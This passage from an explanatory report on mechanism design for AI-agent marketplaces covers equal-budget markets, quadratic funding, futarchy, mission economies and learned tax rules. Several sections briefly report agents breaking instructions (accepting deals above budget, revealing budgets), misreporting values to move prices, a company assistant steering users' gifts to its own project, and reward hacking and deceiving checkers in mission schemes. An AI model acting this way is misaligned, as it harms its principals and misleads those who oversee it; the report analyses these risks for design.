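With equal budgets, prices must make the two users' combined demand equal the supply. Suppose computing is priced at 1.2 credits and data at 0.8. For A, a credit spent on computing is worth 8 ÷ 1.2 = 6.67, and one spent on data is worth 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5. A therefore spends its whole budget of one credit on computing and gets 1 ÷ 1.2 = five-sixths of it. For B, a credit is worth 5 on either, since 6 ÷ 1.2 = 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5. B is therefore willing to buy what A leaves, which is all the data for 0.8 credits and a sixth of the computing for 0.2.

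Neither user would gain by swapping bundles. B's bundle would be worth only 3.33 to A, and A's bundle would be worth 5 to B, the same as B's own. Both users had the same budget and faced the same prices, so each could have bought the other's bundle and chose not to. The same reasoning holds for any number of users and goods, which is why this simple rule is attractive.

When A has three times B's budget, A can afford all the computing and B gets only the data. B values its own bundle at 4 and A's at 6, so B envies A. B could not have bought A's bundle at those prices.

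### What fairness costs

Total welfare is 11.67 with equal budgets and 12 with unequal ones. The second total is the highest possible, because each resource goes to the user who values it more. Tomašev and colleagues call the gap between the highest attainable welfare and the welfare of a fair division the "price of fairness". Here it is 0.33, or about 3%. No other division that passes the envy test has a higher total than the equal-budget one. If A got any more of the computing while B held all the data, B would want to swap, and moving data to A would only lower the total.

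The 3% price of fairness depends on the units used to measure welfare, as does any sum of welfare. If B's welfare is measured in units half the size, B values the computing at 12 and the data at 8. B's choices do not change, so the prices and the division stay the same. But the highest possible total is now 20, which requires giving everything to B, and the equal-budget division scores 16.67. The price of fairness rises to 17%, although nobody's situation has changed. To quote a price of fairness, a designer must therefore decide how to compare one person's welfare with another's, although the equal-budget market can find its division without that comparison.

 

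Maximising the total gain from trade also leaves open how the buyer and seller split it. If an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer, a sale at any price in between creates a total gain of 60, so prices of 41 and 99 are equally good by that measure. *Repeated Bilateral Trade* (2026) recounts a result by Bachoc and colleagues about algorithms that learn what price to post. In some markets, an algorithm can come close to the highest total gain and still keep falling short on the gain of whichever trader does worse, however long it learns. Designers who want a marketplace to divide gains fairly therefore have to make fair division part of the objective.

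### Can agents report what people want?

Equal-budget markets are an old idea, but few people have used them, partly because they require so much information. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents remove this obstacle, so designs that were attractive only in theory become practical. People will not compare thousands of jobs or homes, but an agent can read a paragraph about someone's tastes and do the comparing for them.

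Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested this on 781 people who do paid online tasks. Each participant described their tastes in a short text and then ranked 50 tasks. Most sorted their favourites and left the rest in their original random order, which suggests that people tire of ranking quickly. A language model turned the descriptions into numerical values for every task. The researchers fed these values into a simulated market of the kind Hylland and Zeckhauser designed in 1979, in which everyone gets an equal budget of artificial currency to buy chances of getting each task.

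Two days later, 704 of the participants returned and chose between the tasks that different mechanisms had assigned them, without knowing which mechanism had assigned which task. When many people wanted the same tasks, participants tended to prefer the results of the equal-budget market, or of a lottery that let people choose in random order, to those of a game in which each person applied for one task. When tastes differed, the application game did better. This is good evidence that a short description can carry useful information about what someone wants. It is weaker evidence for the equal-budget market, because the lottery used only people's own incomplete rankings and also did well under competition. The market's larger welfare gains came from simulations that scored the results with the same model-generated values that had produced them.

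Aldridge is more cautious about what agents can report, expecting them to easily supply a few weights, such as how much speed matters against price, but not full rankings. Aldridge also points out that agents now have protocols for using tools, paying and identifying themselves, but none for allocating scarce resources. The equal-budget market would fill that gap, although it would still depend on each agent's information about its user. In Anthropic's office market, for example, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

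### Equal money, unequal agents

Tomašev and colleagues concede that, even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. The example with A and B shows how much clever bidding can achieve.

Suppose B's agent pretends to value the computing at 7.5 and the data at 2.5, while A's agent reports honestly. The price of computing rises to 1.5 and that of data falls to 0.5. A can now afford only two-thirds of the computing. B gets all the data for half a credit and spends the other half on a third of the computing. B's true welfare rises from 5 to 6, and A's falls from 6.67 to 5.33. B overstated its interest in computing, which lowered the price of the data it wanted anyway.

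The result still passes the envy test because both users had one credit and faced the same prices, so the test cannot detect this kind of manipulation. The equal-budget market is not incentive compatible when there are only a few users. In a large market, a single agent barely moves prices and has little to gain by lying, unless many agents run on the same model and lie in the same way.

Haggling leaves even more room for skill. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the price it paid by 1% to 2%, and replacing the seller with one reduced what it received by 7% to 14%. Some agents also broke their instructions, and one of the weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted deals above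 its budget in about 12% of cases. A larger budget could also hurt the buyer, because agents with more to spend bargained less, and some revealed their budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price. This is worrying for a market in which everyone knows everyone else's starting budget.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its office market, where starting budgets were equal. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did, with the same buyer and seller both times. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results from the weaker one. People who cannot tell that they have a worse agent are unlikely to complain or switch.

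More recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether more capable models bargain better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 as the buyer left the seller a gain of $2,823, compared with $1,699 for the older GPT-4o-mini, which bargained harder but closed deals less reliably. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and success across the models it compared, although larger Gemini models did better. A more capable model may therefore close more deals without getting better terms, so its principal could end up worse off than someone with a less capable agent.

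Results also depend on the person instructing the agent. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them, and the results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. The differences depended on who had written the instructions. In Anthropic's market, aggressive instructions made no detectable difference, but aggression is only one way instructions can vary. Giving everyone the same model would probably narrow the gap but not close it.

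Changing the trading rule may do more. Aldridge describes an experiment in which Gode and Sunder let computer programs bid at random and banned only trades at a loss. The market still captured nearly all the available gains. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) reports a simulation in which the same agents gained or lost depending on the market's rule. A single price for everyone would make bargaining skill matter much less, at least for resources that many agents want.

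### People without an agent

An equal-budget market divides resources only among those who take part. If A and B have agents and a third person does not, A and B divide all the computing and data, and the outcome passes the envy test if the test leaves out the third person. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the design needs something extra for people who lack an agent or do not want one.

Evidence from an ordinary market is less bleak. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated car rentals with 200 renters, half of whom received an AI assistant. The contract included a pre-selected optional extra that an assistant could cancel online. In theory, if assisted customers stop paying for the extra, sellers may raise the basic price for everyone, so that people without assistants pay for other people's savings. Using simpler simulated agents, Huang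 and Xiao forecast this burden at $3.60 a day.

It did not appear in the full simulation, which used language models for the renters, assistants and sellers. Assisted renters saved $13.70 a day when sellers kept their terms fixed and $8.70 when sellers could respond. Spending by unassisted renters changed by only $0.40 on average, with a confidence interval from a $0.60 saving to a $1.30 increase. Sellers raised their daily rates but also cut their fees, which helped everyone who had been paying those fees.

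This result is uncertain. The simulated renters opened the terms of the contract on more than 80% of days, while studies of real shoppers put the share at 1% or less. The first ten of the thirty simulated markets alone did suggest a burden. Huang and Xiao also found that the outcome depends on how sellers set their fees, so other sellers could produce a different one. Even with no burden, only people with assistants were better off, by $8.70 a day.

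The marketplace could give everyone a default agent that spends the currency of people who never log in. Shahidi and colleagues warn that an agent supplied by a platform may steer its users towards the platform's interests. An operator that earns a fee on every sale would have a reason to make the default agent buy readily. The agent would also have little information about what users want if they have told it nothing, so a guaranteed minimum of computing hours might serve such people better than a budget the agent spends by guessing.

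### How a fairness rule can block a trade

Budgets matter less when a seller sets a separate price for each buyer. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, cites a field study by Dubé and Misra in which personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price but reduced the total benefit to consumers by 23%, even though more than 60% of consumers got a lower price. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) notes that charging people different prices only moves money between buyer and seller, unless it also changes whether a sale happens or what it includes. Requiring a fair split is a natural response, but Xie's model shows how that can stop the sale altogether.

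Suppose both principals instruct their agents to divide the gain from a sale equally, and the item costs the seller 40. The seller's agent estimates from the buyer's past purchases that the item is worth 100 to the buyer, so it calculates a gain of 60 and a fair price of 70. The buyer's agent uses its knowledge of its user's plans to estimate a value of 70, so it calculates a gain of 30 and will pay no more than 55. The seller's agent offers 70 and the buyer's agent refuses. No sale takes place, even though both agents follow the same rule and estimate that the item is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

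Xie's version sets aside a share of the item's value for the buyer rather than a share of the gain, but the conclusion is the same. If the two shares are equal, trade requires the seller's estimate to be no higher than the buyer's. A seller's estimate of 71 against a buyer's estimate of 70 would block the sale. If the seller's estimate is lower, the sale goes through at a price that is better than fair by the buyer's estimate. Two people might ignore a small difference and settle, but Xie assumes that the agents cannot override their instructions. That restriction makes sense as protection against manipulation, but it also prevents the agents from settling.

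Verification can help if the marketplace specifies what must be proved. A cryptographic proof might show that the seller's agent applied the equal-split rule to an estimate of 100. This would rule out cheating, so a buyer's agent that had refused only because of that possibility could now accept. The proof would not show that the estimate is correct, so a buyer's agent that still estimates the item's value at 70 would have no new reason to accept.

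Evidence about the estimate itself could help more. If the seller's agent shows that its data are good, the buyer's agent may raise its estimate. At an estimate of 100 it would accept the price of 70, but at 85 it would pay no more than 62.50 and the sale would still fail. The buyer has reason to be wary of such evidence, because proof that an item is worth a lot to them also helps the seller justify a higher price. Xie finds that sellers may therefore provide too much verification when it supports higher prices, and too little when its main benefit is to save buyers from checking for themselves.

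Proof of restraint can also change the instructions principals give their agents. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a buyer facing an opaque seller tells its agent to insist on keeping 25% of the item's value. Once the seller can prove that it follows a restrained pricing rule, the buyer lowers the demand to 5%, and more trades go through. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, and nobody has yet measured how often it does.

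A proof cannot settle a real conflict over shares, such as when the buyer demands half the gain and the seller offers a quarter. Perfect records would only make that disagreement clearer. A proof also cannot establish what the item is worth to the buyer, or that an equal split is the right rule.

The buyer's agent could try to save the sale by revealing its estimate of 70, so that the seller's agent recalculates and offers 55. But a buyer's agent that expects this response does better by claiming an estimate of 50, which lowers the price to 45. Xie suggests letting the buyer prove its price limit without revealing its full valuation. That would protect the buyer's privacy, but the buyer's principal still chooses the limit and can set it lower to seek a lower price.

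## Funding public goods and shared goals

The rules described so far divide things that one user can have only if another goes without. A public good such as the list of fraudulent sellers needs a different kind of rule, because every user can benefit from it at once.

Suppose each of 100 users gets a benefit, in credits, equal to twice the square root of what the marketplace spends on the list. If the list depends on voluntary gifts, it gets 1 credit in total. A second credit would add about 83 credits of benefit for the group but only 0.83 for the user who pays it, so no loyal agent pays. The efficient amount is 10,000 credits, because up to that point each extra credit adds more than one credit of benefit for the group.

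A vote to tax everyone would work well here because the users are identical. When users differ, though, the result of a majority vote depends on what the middle voter wants. If only 30 of the 100 users ever deal with the sellers on the list, the other 70 can vote the tax down, however much the 30 lose to fraud.

### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose that a sponsor top up people's gifts by a formula. If person $i$ gives $c_i$, the project receives the square of the sum of the square roots:

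$$F = \left(\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2} + \dots + \sqrt{c_n}\right)^2.$$

| Who gives | Paid in | Project receives | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 1 credit each | 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| One person, 100 credits | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One operator, 1 credit through each of 100 agent identities | 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 |

The single donor gets no subsidy because a project with one supporter is much like a private purchase. The third row shows the design's main weakness.

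The formula reaches the efficient amount because of what it does to each person's incentive. When person $i$ gives slightly more, the project's funding rises by the sum of everyone's square roots divided by $\sqrt{c_i}$ for each extra credit. A self-interested person keeps giving until the resulting benefit to them is worth exactly what they pay, which happens when

$$\text{benefit to } i \text{ of one more credit of funding} = \frac{\sqrt{c_i}}{\sqrt{c_1} + \dots + \sqrt{c_n}}.$$

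The right-hand side is person $i$'s share of the sum of square roots, and everyone's shares add up to 1. So the last credit of funding brings the whole group one credit's worth of benefit, which is the condition for efficiency. In the fraud-list example, if 99 users give 1 credit each, the last user's net benefit is 199 if they also give 1, and 198 if they give nothing or 4. So everyone gives 1, and the list gets its 10,000 credits.

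Someone has to supply the other 9,900 credits. If the marketplace taxes all users equally and they take the tax into account, each gives only about a quarter of a credit and the list gets about 2,525. An outside sponsor avoids this problem but has a limited budget. Buterin and colleagues therefore suggest a blend, in which the project receives α times the quadratic amount plus 1 − α times the total of the gifts. With α at one-tenth, once users had adjusted to the smaller subsidy, the list would get about 119 credits, which is far too little but much more than the 1 credit it would get with no subsidy.

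The efficiency result also requires that people act separately, that the sponsor can tell them apart, and that a credit counts the same whoever holds it. Buterin and colleagues say that they assume a fair distribution of wealth. Quadratic funding reduces the influence of large budgets but does not remove it. A firm that gives 100 credits still adds ten times as much to the sum of square roots as a student who gives 1.

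### Fake identities and friendly backers

If the operator in the third row owns the project, it turns 100 credits into 10,000. Lowering α shrinks this profit but does not remove it. Buterin and colleagues calculate that with α at one-tenth, a fraudster needs more than ten identities to make money, but they count only the subsidised part of the payout. Under their full formula, two identities that give 1 credit each get back 2.2 credits in total.

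The crowdfunding platform Gitcoin has used quadratic funding for open-source software and other public goods since soon after the idea appeared. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) describes its rounds, which last a set time and usually divide a fixed pool of $50,000 to $200,000 among projects that people have vetted by hand. The fixed pool limits the sponsor's losses, but any money a fraudster gets comes from honest projects. If a real fraud list and a fake project each attract 100 contributions of 1 credit, and the sponsor divides 1,000 credits in proportion to the formula's subsidies, each gets 500. Gitcoin had run at least eighteen rounds by late 2023. That is good evidence that the format is workable, but weaker evidence that the money went where it did the most good, because nobody directly observes how much each project benefits people.

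Gitcoin's main defence against fake identities is Gitcoin Passport. Users link social media accounts and put up some tokens to show that they are real and distinct people (*Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics*, 2024). Putting a price on identities does not help much by itself. Under the uncapped formula, two identities that cost 50 credits each and give 60 each would cost 220 in all and return 240. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates the effect of splitting funds among identities in quadratic voting, a related system, in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that manage shared funds through votes recorded on a blockchain. At the trading platform Uniswap, about $74,900 split among many wallets could match all the honest voting power, while the same sum in one wallet would reach only 0.38% of it. This estimate is calculated rather than based on an actual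 attack, and it leaves out the extra voters an attack might provoke.

For a stronger check, Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to one unique human. Some systems establish this by scanning people's irises, others by asking verified people to vouch for newcomers. *New Online Communities* (2023) proposes using a machine-learning model to look for fake voters based on who voted for what. Buterin and colleagues also consider letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. If 100 fake identities each gave 1 credit and 50 honest users each paid 1 to object, the project would receive the square of 100 − 50, or 2,500. But people could also use this to defund projects they merely dislike.

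These identity checks don't prevent real people from coordinating. Buterin and colleagues expect many such schemes to collapse because members can gain by cheating the group. In their example, 100 people each put $1,000 into a project and split the proceeds. With α at one-tenth, each makes about $9,000 in profit. A member who secretly gives nothing still collects a share and ends up about $800 better off than by contributing.

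This reassurance is weaker when the same people take part in repeated funding rounds. In *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020), two project owners each split their credits between their own project and the other's. If each has 100 credits, both projects receive 200, so each owner doubles their credits. An owner whose partner does not reciprocate loses 50 but can retaliate in the next round, and that threat can sustain the arrangement indefinitely.

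AI agents could make coordination harder to detect. People have little time to study hundreds of projects, and *DAO-AI* (2025) notes that turnout in DAO votes is often well below 10%. It presents a language-model agent that reads a proposal and its context and decides how to vote, though only in simulation. An agent like this could help people fund projects they would otherwise never hear about. But suppose 100 verified people each let the same company's assistant give away 1 credit, and the assistant favours the company's own project. Under quadratic funding, the project receives 10,000 credits, and every identity check passes. Proof of personhood guarantees that there are 100 people, but not that they judged the project separately, which quadratic funding requires.

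### Futarchy

DAOs have mostly relied on voting, and some of their backers are disappointed with it. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, quotes the investor Ali Yahya as saying that "direct democracy is a bad idea". The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, had already proposed combining voting with betting markets in a system he called futarchy. Elected representatives define a measure of welfare, and officials calculate it after the fact. Speculators bet on how each proposed policy would affect the measure. A proposal becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise expected welfare.

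Suppose the marketplace is deciding whether to adopt a reserve of computing hours for medical emergencies. A year from now it will calculate a welfare score between 0 and 1, and traders can buy claims that pay the score in credits. They trade these claims in two markets. Trades in the first count only if the marketplace adopts the reserve, and trades in the second count only if it does not.

If the claims trade at 0.62 in the first market and 0.58 in the second, traders expect a higher score with the reserve, so the marketplace adopts it. It then cancels every trade in the second market and returns the money. Someone who bought at 0.62 in the first market gains 0.08 if the score is 0.70 and loses 0.12 if it is 0.50. "Clearly" also needs a definition. In an example about firing a company's chief executive, Hanson suggests that the best offer to buy in one market should exceed the best offer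 to sell in the other for 90% of the final week.

Betting markets are attractive because anyone who knows the price is wrong can make money by correcting it. Hanson reports that they came closer than major opinion polls to the results of American presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. This is good evidence that markets can forecast, but weaker evidence that they can choose policies, because nobody was using those prices to decide who became president or how many printers to sell.

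### Choosing the measure

Hanson calls his measure of welfare GDP+, an improved version of gross domestic product. One simple form adds up the square root of each group's income. Two groups with incomes of 100 and 4 score 10 + 2 = 12, while incomes of 64 and 36 score 8 + 6 = 14, even though total income is slightly lower. Replacing the square root with another function would change how much equality raises the score. Hanson also considers giving any person in the world a tenth of a citizen's weight, and allies and likely immigrants half, but betting markets cannot determine whether those weights are right.

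Representatives could also write their preferred policies into the welfare measure. If they want a particular road, they can define welfare so that the score rises sharply when the road is built, and speculators would have to predict that the road raises welfare. Hanson would let courts strike down such definitions. He argues that the worst outcome would be something like ordinary democracy. That seems right, but the betting would then achieve very little.

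A welfare measure written in good faith can still leave out something important. Hanson proposes adding another market, where traders bet on welfare as representatives will define it a year later. If traders expect representatives to notice the omission and correct it, their bets can block a harmful policy in the meantime. This works only if the representatives eventually notice the omission.

### Manipulation and the problem of cause

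A trader might lose money on purpose to push a policy through. Hanson replies that people who trade for reasons other than information attract better-informed traders, who profit by betting against them. He cites laboratory experiments in which manipulators did not make prices less accurate. But a trader can also distort a decision for profit, as Othman and Sandholm showed in work that *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises.

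Suppose claims on the score with the reserve trade at 0.8, which is accurate. Claims on the score without the reserve trade at 0.3, but one trader knows that score would be 0.6. If the marketplace adopts the reserve, it cancels all trades in the no-reserve market, so the trader earns nothing from this knowledge. The trader therefore buys no-reserve claims until their price reaches 0.5 and sells reserve claims until their price falls to 0.4. The marketplace then rejects the reserve and cancels the trader's low-priced sales. The trader collects 0.6 on each claim bought for at most 0.5, and the marketplace gets a score of 0.6 instead of 0.8.

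Other traders can stop this by buying the underpriced claims in time, so the trick works best in a thin market just before the deadline. A more reliable defence is to make the decision partly random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a rule, due to Chen and colleagues, under which the marketplace usually picks the option with the better forecast but sometimes picks another. With suitably scaled payouts, honest forecasts then pay best, because any option might be chosen. The drawback is that the marketplace must occasionally adopt a policy with a worse forecast.

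Randomness also helps with a subtler problem, which Hanson's *Conditional Markets* lists as "decision selection bias". The two prices predict outcomes with and without the policy, but the difference between them may not be the policy's effect. Suppose the reserve would lower the score by 0.05 in any year, from 0.80 to 0.75 when computing is plentiful and from 0.40 to 0.35 when it is scarce. If traders expect the operator to allow the reserve only when computing is plentiful, the price with the reserve will be 0.75 and the price without it 0.40. The market then strongly favours a harmful policy, even though every trader has forecast correctly.

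If prices alone determine the decision, the operator's discretion cannot cause this error. Adding a veto brings the problem back, because traders must then guess when someone would use it.

### Futarchy in practice

The best-known test is MetaDAO, a platform on the blockchain Solana. Traders bet on whether passing or rejecting a proposal would raise the price of the organisation's token, according to Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*. Two established projects, Jito and Drift, tried this for some decisions but kept a presence on a rival platform for ordinary token voting. MetaDAO's founder admitted underestimating how hard the system would be for people to learn.

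Use has grown since, but from a low base. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported in October 2026 that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, an average of about $2.3 million each. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* put MetaDAO's revenue at about $2.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, its first quarter with operating income. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* put revenue for the following quarter at $556,000, a fall of nearly 80%. Neither revenue figure measures whether the markets chose good policies.

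A proposal can win market approval and still not be carried out. In June 2026, according to the trade site Solana Compass, MetaDAO's markets approved an offer to buy out holders of a token called ZKFG at up to $0.15 per token, but the offer never went ahead. It took three attempts to pass a workable proposal, with an expected payout of between $450,000 and $585,000. Hanson had anticipated this kind of problem and wanted each proposal to name someone to interpret it, as a contract can name an arbitrator.

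People also keep some control over what the markets may decide. According to a filing summarised by Blockworks, MetaDAO makes all its decisions through futarchy, but any three of six keyholders can cancel proposals. This veto is a sensible protection against attacks, but it also makes prices harder to interpret.

The larger limitation is that a token's price measures the interests of its holders, so a policy that cheats customers or pollutes a river can still raise the price. MetaDAO therefore tests Hanson's betting markets but hardly his idea of choosing the measure democratically. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may determine the values built into such a market, even if a routine vote approves the market.

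### Mission economies

Tomašev and colleagues describe a more direct approach, which builds on the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on organising economic policy around large public missions. A society chooses a goal, such as reducing plastic pollution or preventing pandemics, and agents earn a special currency for work that contributes to it.

In the marketplace, the mission might be to shorten delays for urgent medical computing. An agent that gave up its slot to a hospital would earn mission credits, which it could later spend on computing for its own principal. If it needed another agent's help, that agent would earn a share of the credits. Each mission could have its own currency, so that a failure in one would be less likely to spread to the others.

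How readily agents give up slots for the mission depends on what the mission currency buys. If a mission credit buys computing worth 5 ordinary credits, and giving up a slot earns one mission credit, an agent will give up a slot worth 4 to its principal but keep one worth 6. The exchange rate determines how much other work the marketplace will sacrifice for faster medical computing, so whoever sets it is making a value judgment, even if it looks like a technical setting.

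Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a mission may be easier to specify than human values because its objectives are clearer. This is plausible, since "shorten medical delays" leaves out nearly everything people disagree about. But they also assume that consensus and suitable democratic processes have produced the mission, which skips much of the difficulty. Someone must already have decided that medical delays matter more than students' deadlines, and a vote among several possible missions can produce a cycle with no clear winner, as Arrow's theorem leads one to expect.

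A clear mission can also be hard to measure. If agents earn a credit for every urgent job they speed up, they can divide one job into ten and collect ten credits. If the marketplace rewards them for reducing the typical delay, they can neglect the few slowest cases, which may be the most serious. Researchers call this reward hacking. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this danger and the related one that agents will deceive whoever checks their work.

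Tomašev and colleagues also report that mission-oriented policies have yet to produce results in many areas. Critics object that governments impose missions from above, favour particular industries and overlook harm to other goals, as when an environmental mission holds back growth in poor countries. Tomašev and colleagues hope that agents will be easier to steer than people. The simulated agents that took over the cheap fast lane despite instructions to behave fairly offer mixed support for this. Agents that follow incentives more readily than instructions should respond well to mission credits, but they should also exploit loopholes in the rules for earning them. Small trials would be a reasonable way to test how agents respond, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with a system such as a university's energy grid or the water supply of one farming district.

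### Where the judgment enters

The three designs can treat the same dispute very differently. Suppose the marketplace has 10,000 credits to spend on public goods. A hundred users want the fraud list and would give 1 credit each. Six small clinics want a free medical translation service and would give 25 each.

Quadratic funding uses contributions to judge how much each project should get. The formula gives the list 10,000 credits and the translation service 900, although the clinics offered more in total. If the marketplace divides its fixed pool in proportion to the subsidies, the list gets about 93% of it. This seems right if willingness to pay is a fair guide to benefit, but wrong if the clinics' patients would gain a great deal and have no agents or credits. People also make a judgment before anyone contributes, when they vet the projects and decide which ones count as public goods.

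Under futarchy, the choice between the fraud list and the translation service depends on what the welfare score measures. Speculators will favour the list if the score mainly counts money lost to fraud, but they will favour the translation service if it gives enough weight to medical care, even if they don't care about patients. A mission to improve medical care would favour the translation service from the start, because work on the fraud list would earn no mission credits, however many buyers it protected.

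The designs also differ in how easily people can correct a mistake. A donor who regrets supporting the fraud list can give to something else in the next round. Changing a welfare measure takes a new vote, and it can change the value of bets that traders made under the old definition. Agents that have saved mission credits have a similar stake in the old mission, because those credits may lose their value if the marketplace abandons it.

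## Redistribution rules designed by machine learning

Machine learning allows a designer to start from a goal and search for a rule that serves it. Quadratic funding, by contrast, started from a formula, and its inventors then worked out how people would respond. The designer expresses the goal as a score, builds a simulated population, and has a program try one rule after another on it, keeping the changes that raise the score. The program usually learns by reinforcement learning, in which it acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually takes the rewarded actions more often. The marketplace's operator could use this method to decide how to share surplus fees among users, because the best rule depends on how users would react to it, which is hard to work out by hand.

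The two best-known attempts date from 2020 to 2022. One is about how to set taxes, and the other is about how to share a joint investment. They are old for AI research, but later work still builds on them.

### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small video game in which four simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The least skilled worker earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled earns 22.2. Each worker learns to earn more coins for less labour, a process the researchers call the inner loop. The less skilled workers soon gave up building and sold materials to the most skilled one, although nobody had programmed them to specialise.

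In the outer loop, a planner program learns to set income taxes. Each game has ten tax periods. The planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every period, and the game divides the revenue equally among the workers when the period ends. The planner has data on what workers own and trade, but not on how skilled they are. Training both loops together is unstable, because a worker who faces a random 90% tax early on may learn that working is never worthwhile. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes with a cap of 10% and raised the cap slowly.

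They compared the planner with no taxes at all, with the US federal rates of 2018, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Saez's formula gives the best tax rate on an extra coin of income at any income level:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{1 - G}{1 - G + \alpha e}.$$

Here *G* is the value society places on an extra coin for people above that income, relative to a value of 1 for the average person, and *α* measures how quickly incomes thin out above it. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%. If *G* is 0.4 and *α* is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 26%, while an elasticity of 3 gives 9%.

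The planner raised equality by 47% compared with no taxes and lowered productivity by 11%. Its score, equality multiplied by productivity, rose by about 31% and was 16% higher than the Saez formula's. The revised paper, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), used the elasticity that worked best for the Saez formula and reported that the planner still led by 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. In a much simpler economy that fits Saez's assumptions, the planner set nearly the same taxes as the formula, which is some evidence that the method works.

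The formula probably fell behind in the larger game because workers there depend on one another. When taxes on the best builder rise, that builder buys less wood and stone, so the gatherers earn less too. Saez's analysis treats each person's response separately, so it leaves out this effect. A standard estimate from the game's data put the elasticity at 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3.

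The workers also learned to avoid taxes by alternating between high and low incomes, because some higher brackets had lower rates. The planner still kept its lead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes later work by Mi and colleagues that extended the approach to ten thousand simulated households. In that work, learning methods again beat older ones, and households again learned to avoid taxes.

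### What the score counted

Equality times productivity sounds like an even-handed compromise, but it says something quite specific about whose coins matter. Zheng and colleagues defined productivity as the workers' total coins, and equality as 1 minus a rescaled Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. If $x_1$ is the poorest of four workers' final holdings and $x_4$ the richest, the product simplifies to

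$$2x_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_3 + 0 \cdot x_4.$$

An extra coin for the richest worker adds nothing to this score, because the gain in productivity exactly cancels the loss in equality. The richest worker affects the score only by paying taxes and buying from the others. The score also does not account for how hard anyone worked. People would disagree about whether to accept these weights, and few would guess them from the words "equality times productivity".

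The second objective does count labour. It adds up the workers' welfare, weighting each worker by the inverse of their income, so someone who earns 50 coins counts four times as much as someone who earns 200. The choice of objective changes which existing policy looks better. The Saez taxes always scored higher than the US federal rates on the income-weighted objective, but the federal rates often did better on equality times productivity. Rawat calls the AI Economist's results "suggestive rather than decisive", partly because the ranking depends on the welfare function and partly because real people respond to taxes in ways the game does not allow.

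The researchers chose both objectives, and the players had no say. The resulting taxes might also be hard to justify to voters, even though dividing the revenue equally left less skilled workers better off overall. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep mechanism design* that the planner taxed every income level at more than 50%, and lower incomes at up to 80%.

Designers can avoid fixing the weights in advance by searching for many rules at once. Rawat describes a climate model by Biswas and colleagues (2025) that runs the search a hundred times with different weights on temperature and economic output, and keeps each policy that no other policy beats on both. People can then choose among the remaining policies, knowing how each trades off temperature against output. The marketplace could do the same with medical delays and total output, although its users would still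 have to agree on which two or three things to measure.

### The tax test with people

Zheng and colleagues also had people play the game for money under a fixed tax schedule taken from the simulations. The schedule did about as well as the Saez taxes on equality times productivity, and better on the income-weighted objective. This is weak evidence that the simulated results carry over, because the researchers had to switch off trading, which was the main reason the planner had beaten the Saez formula. No trading interface they tried was usable enough. They also left out 14 of the 125 games because output was very low. Some players spent their time blocking others from the wood and stone, which the simulated workers had never learned to do.

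The 2021 paper uses only simulations and calls its results "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". Tacchetti and colleagues describe the earlier results with people as "somewhat equivocal".

### Democratic AI

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let the players' votes set the objective. Their game is a version of the public-goods problem, with four players and ten rounds. One player receives 10 coins every round, and the other three all receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a rule divides it among the players.

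The researchers took three rules from political philosophy as baselines. Write $c_i$ for what player $i$ contributes, $e_i$ for what that player received, and $C$ for everyone's contributions together. The payouts are

$$\text{strict egalitarian: } \frac{1.6\,C}{4}, \qquad \text{libertarian: } 1.6\,c_i, \qquad \text{liberal egalitarian: } 1.6\,C \times \frac{c_i/e_i}{\sum_j c_j/e_j}.$$

The first rule shares the fund equally. The second returns each person's contribution, with growth. The third pays each person according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, on the view that people are responsible for their choices but not for their starting position.

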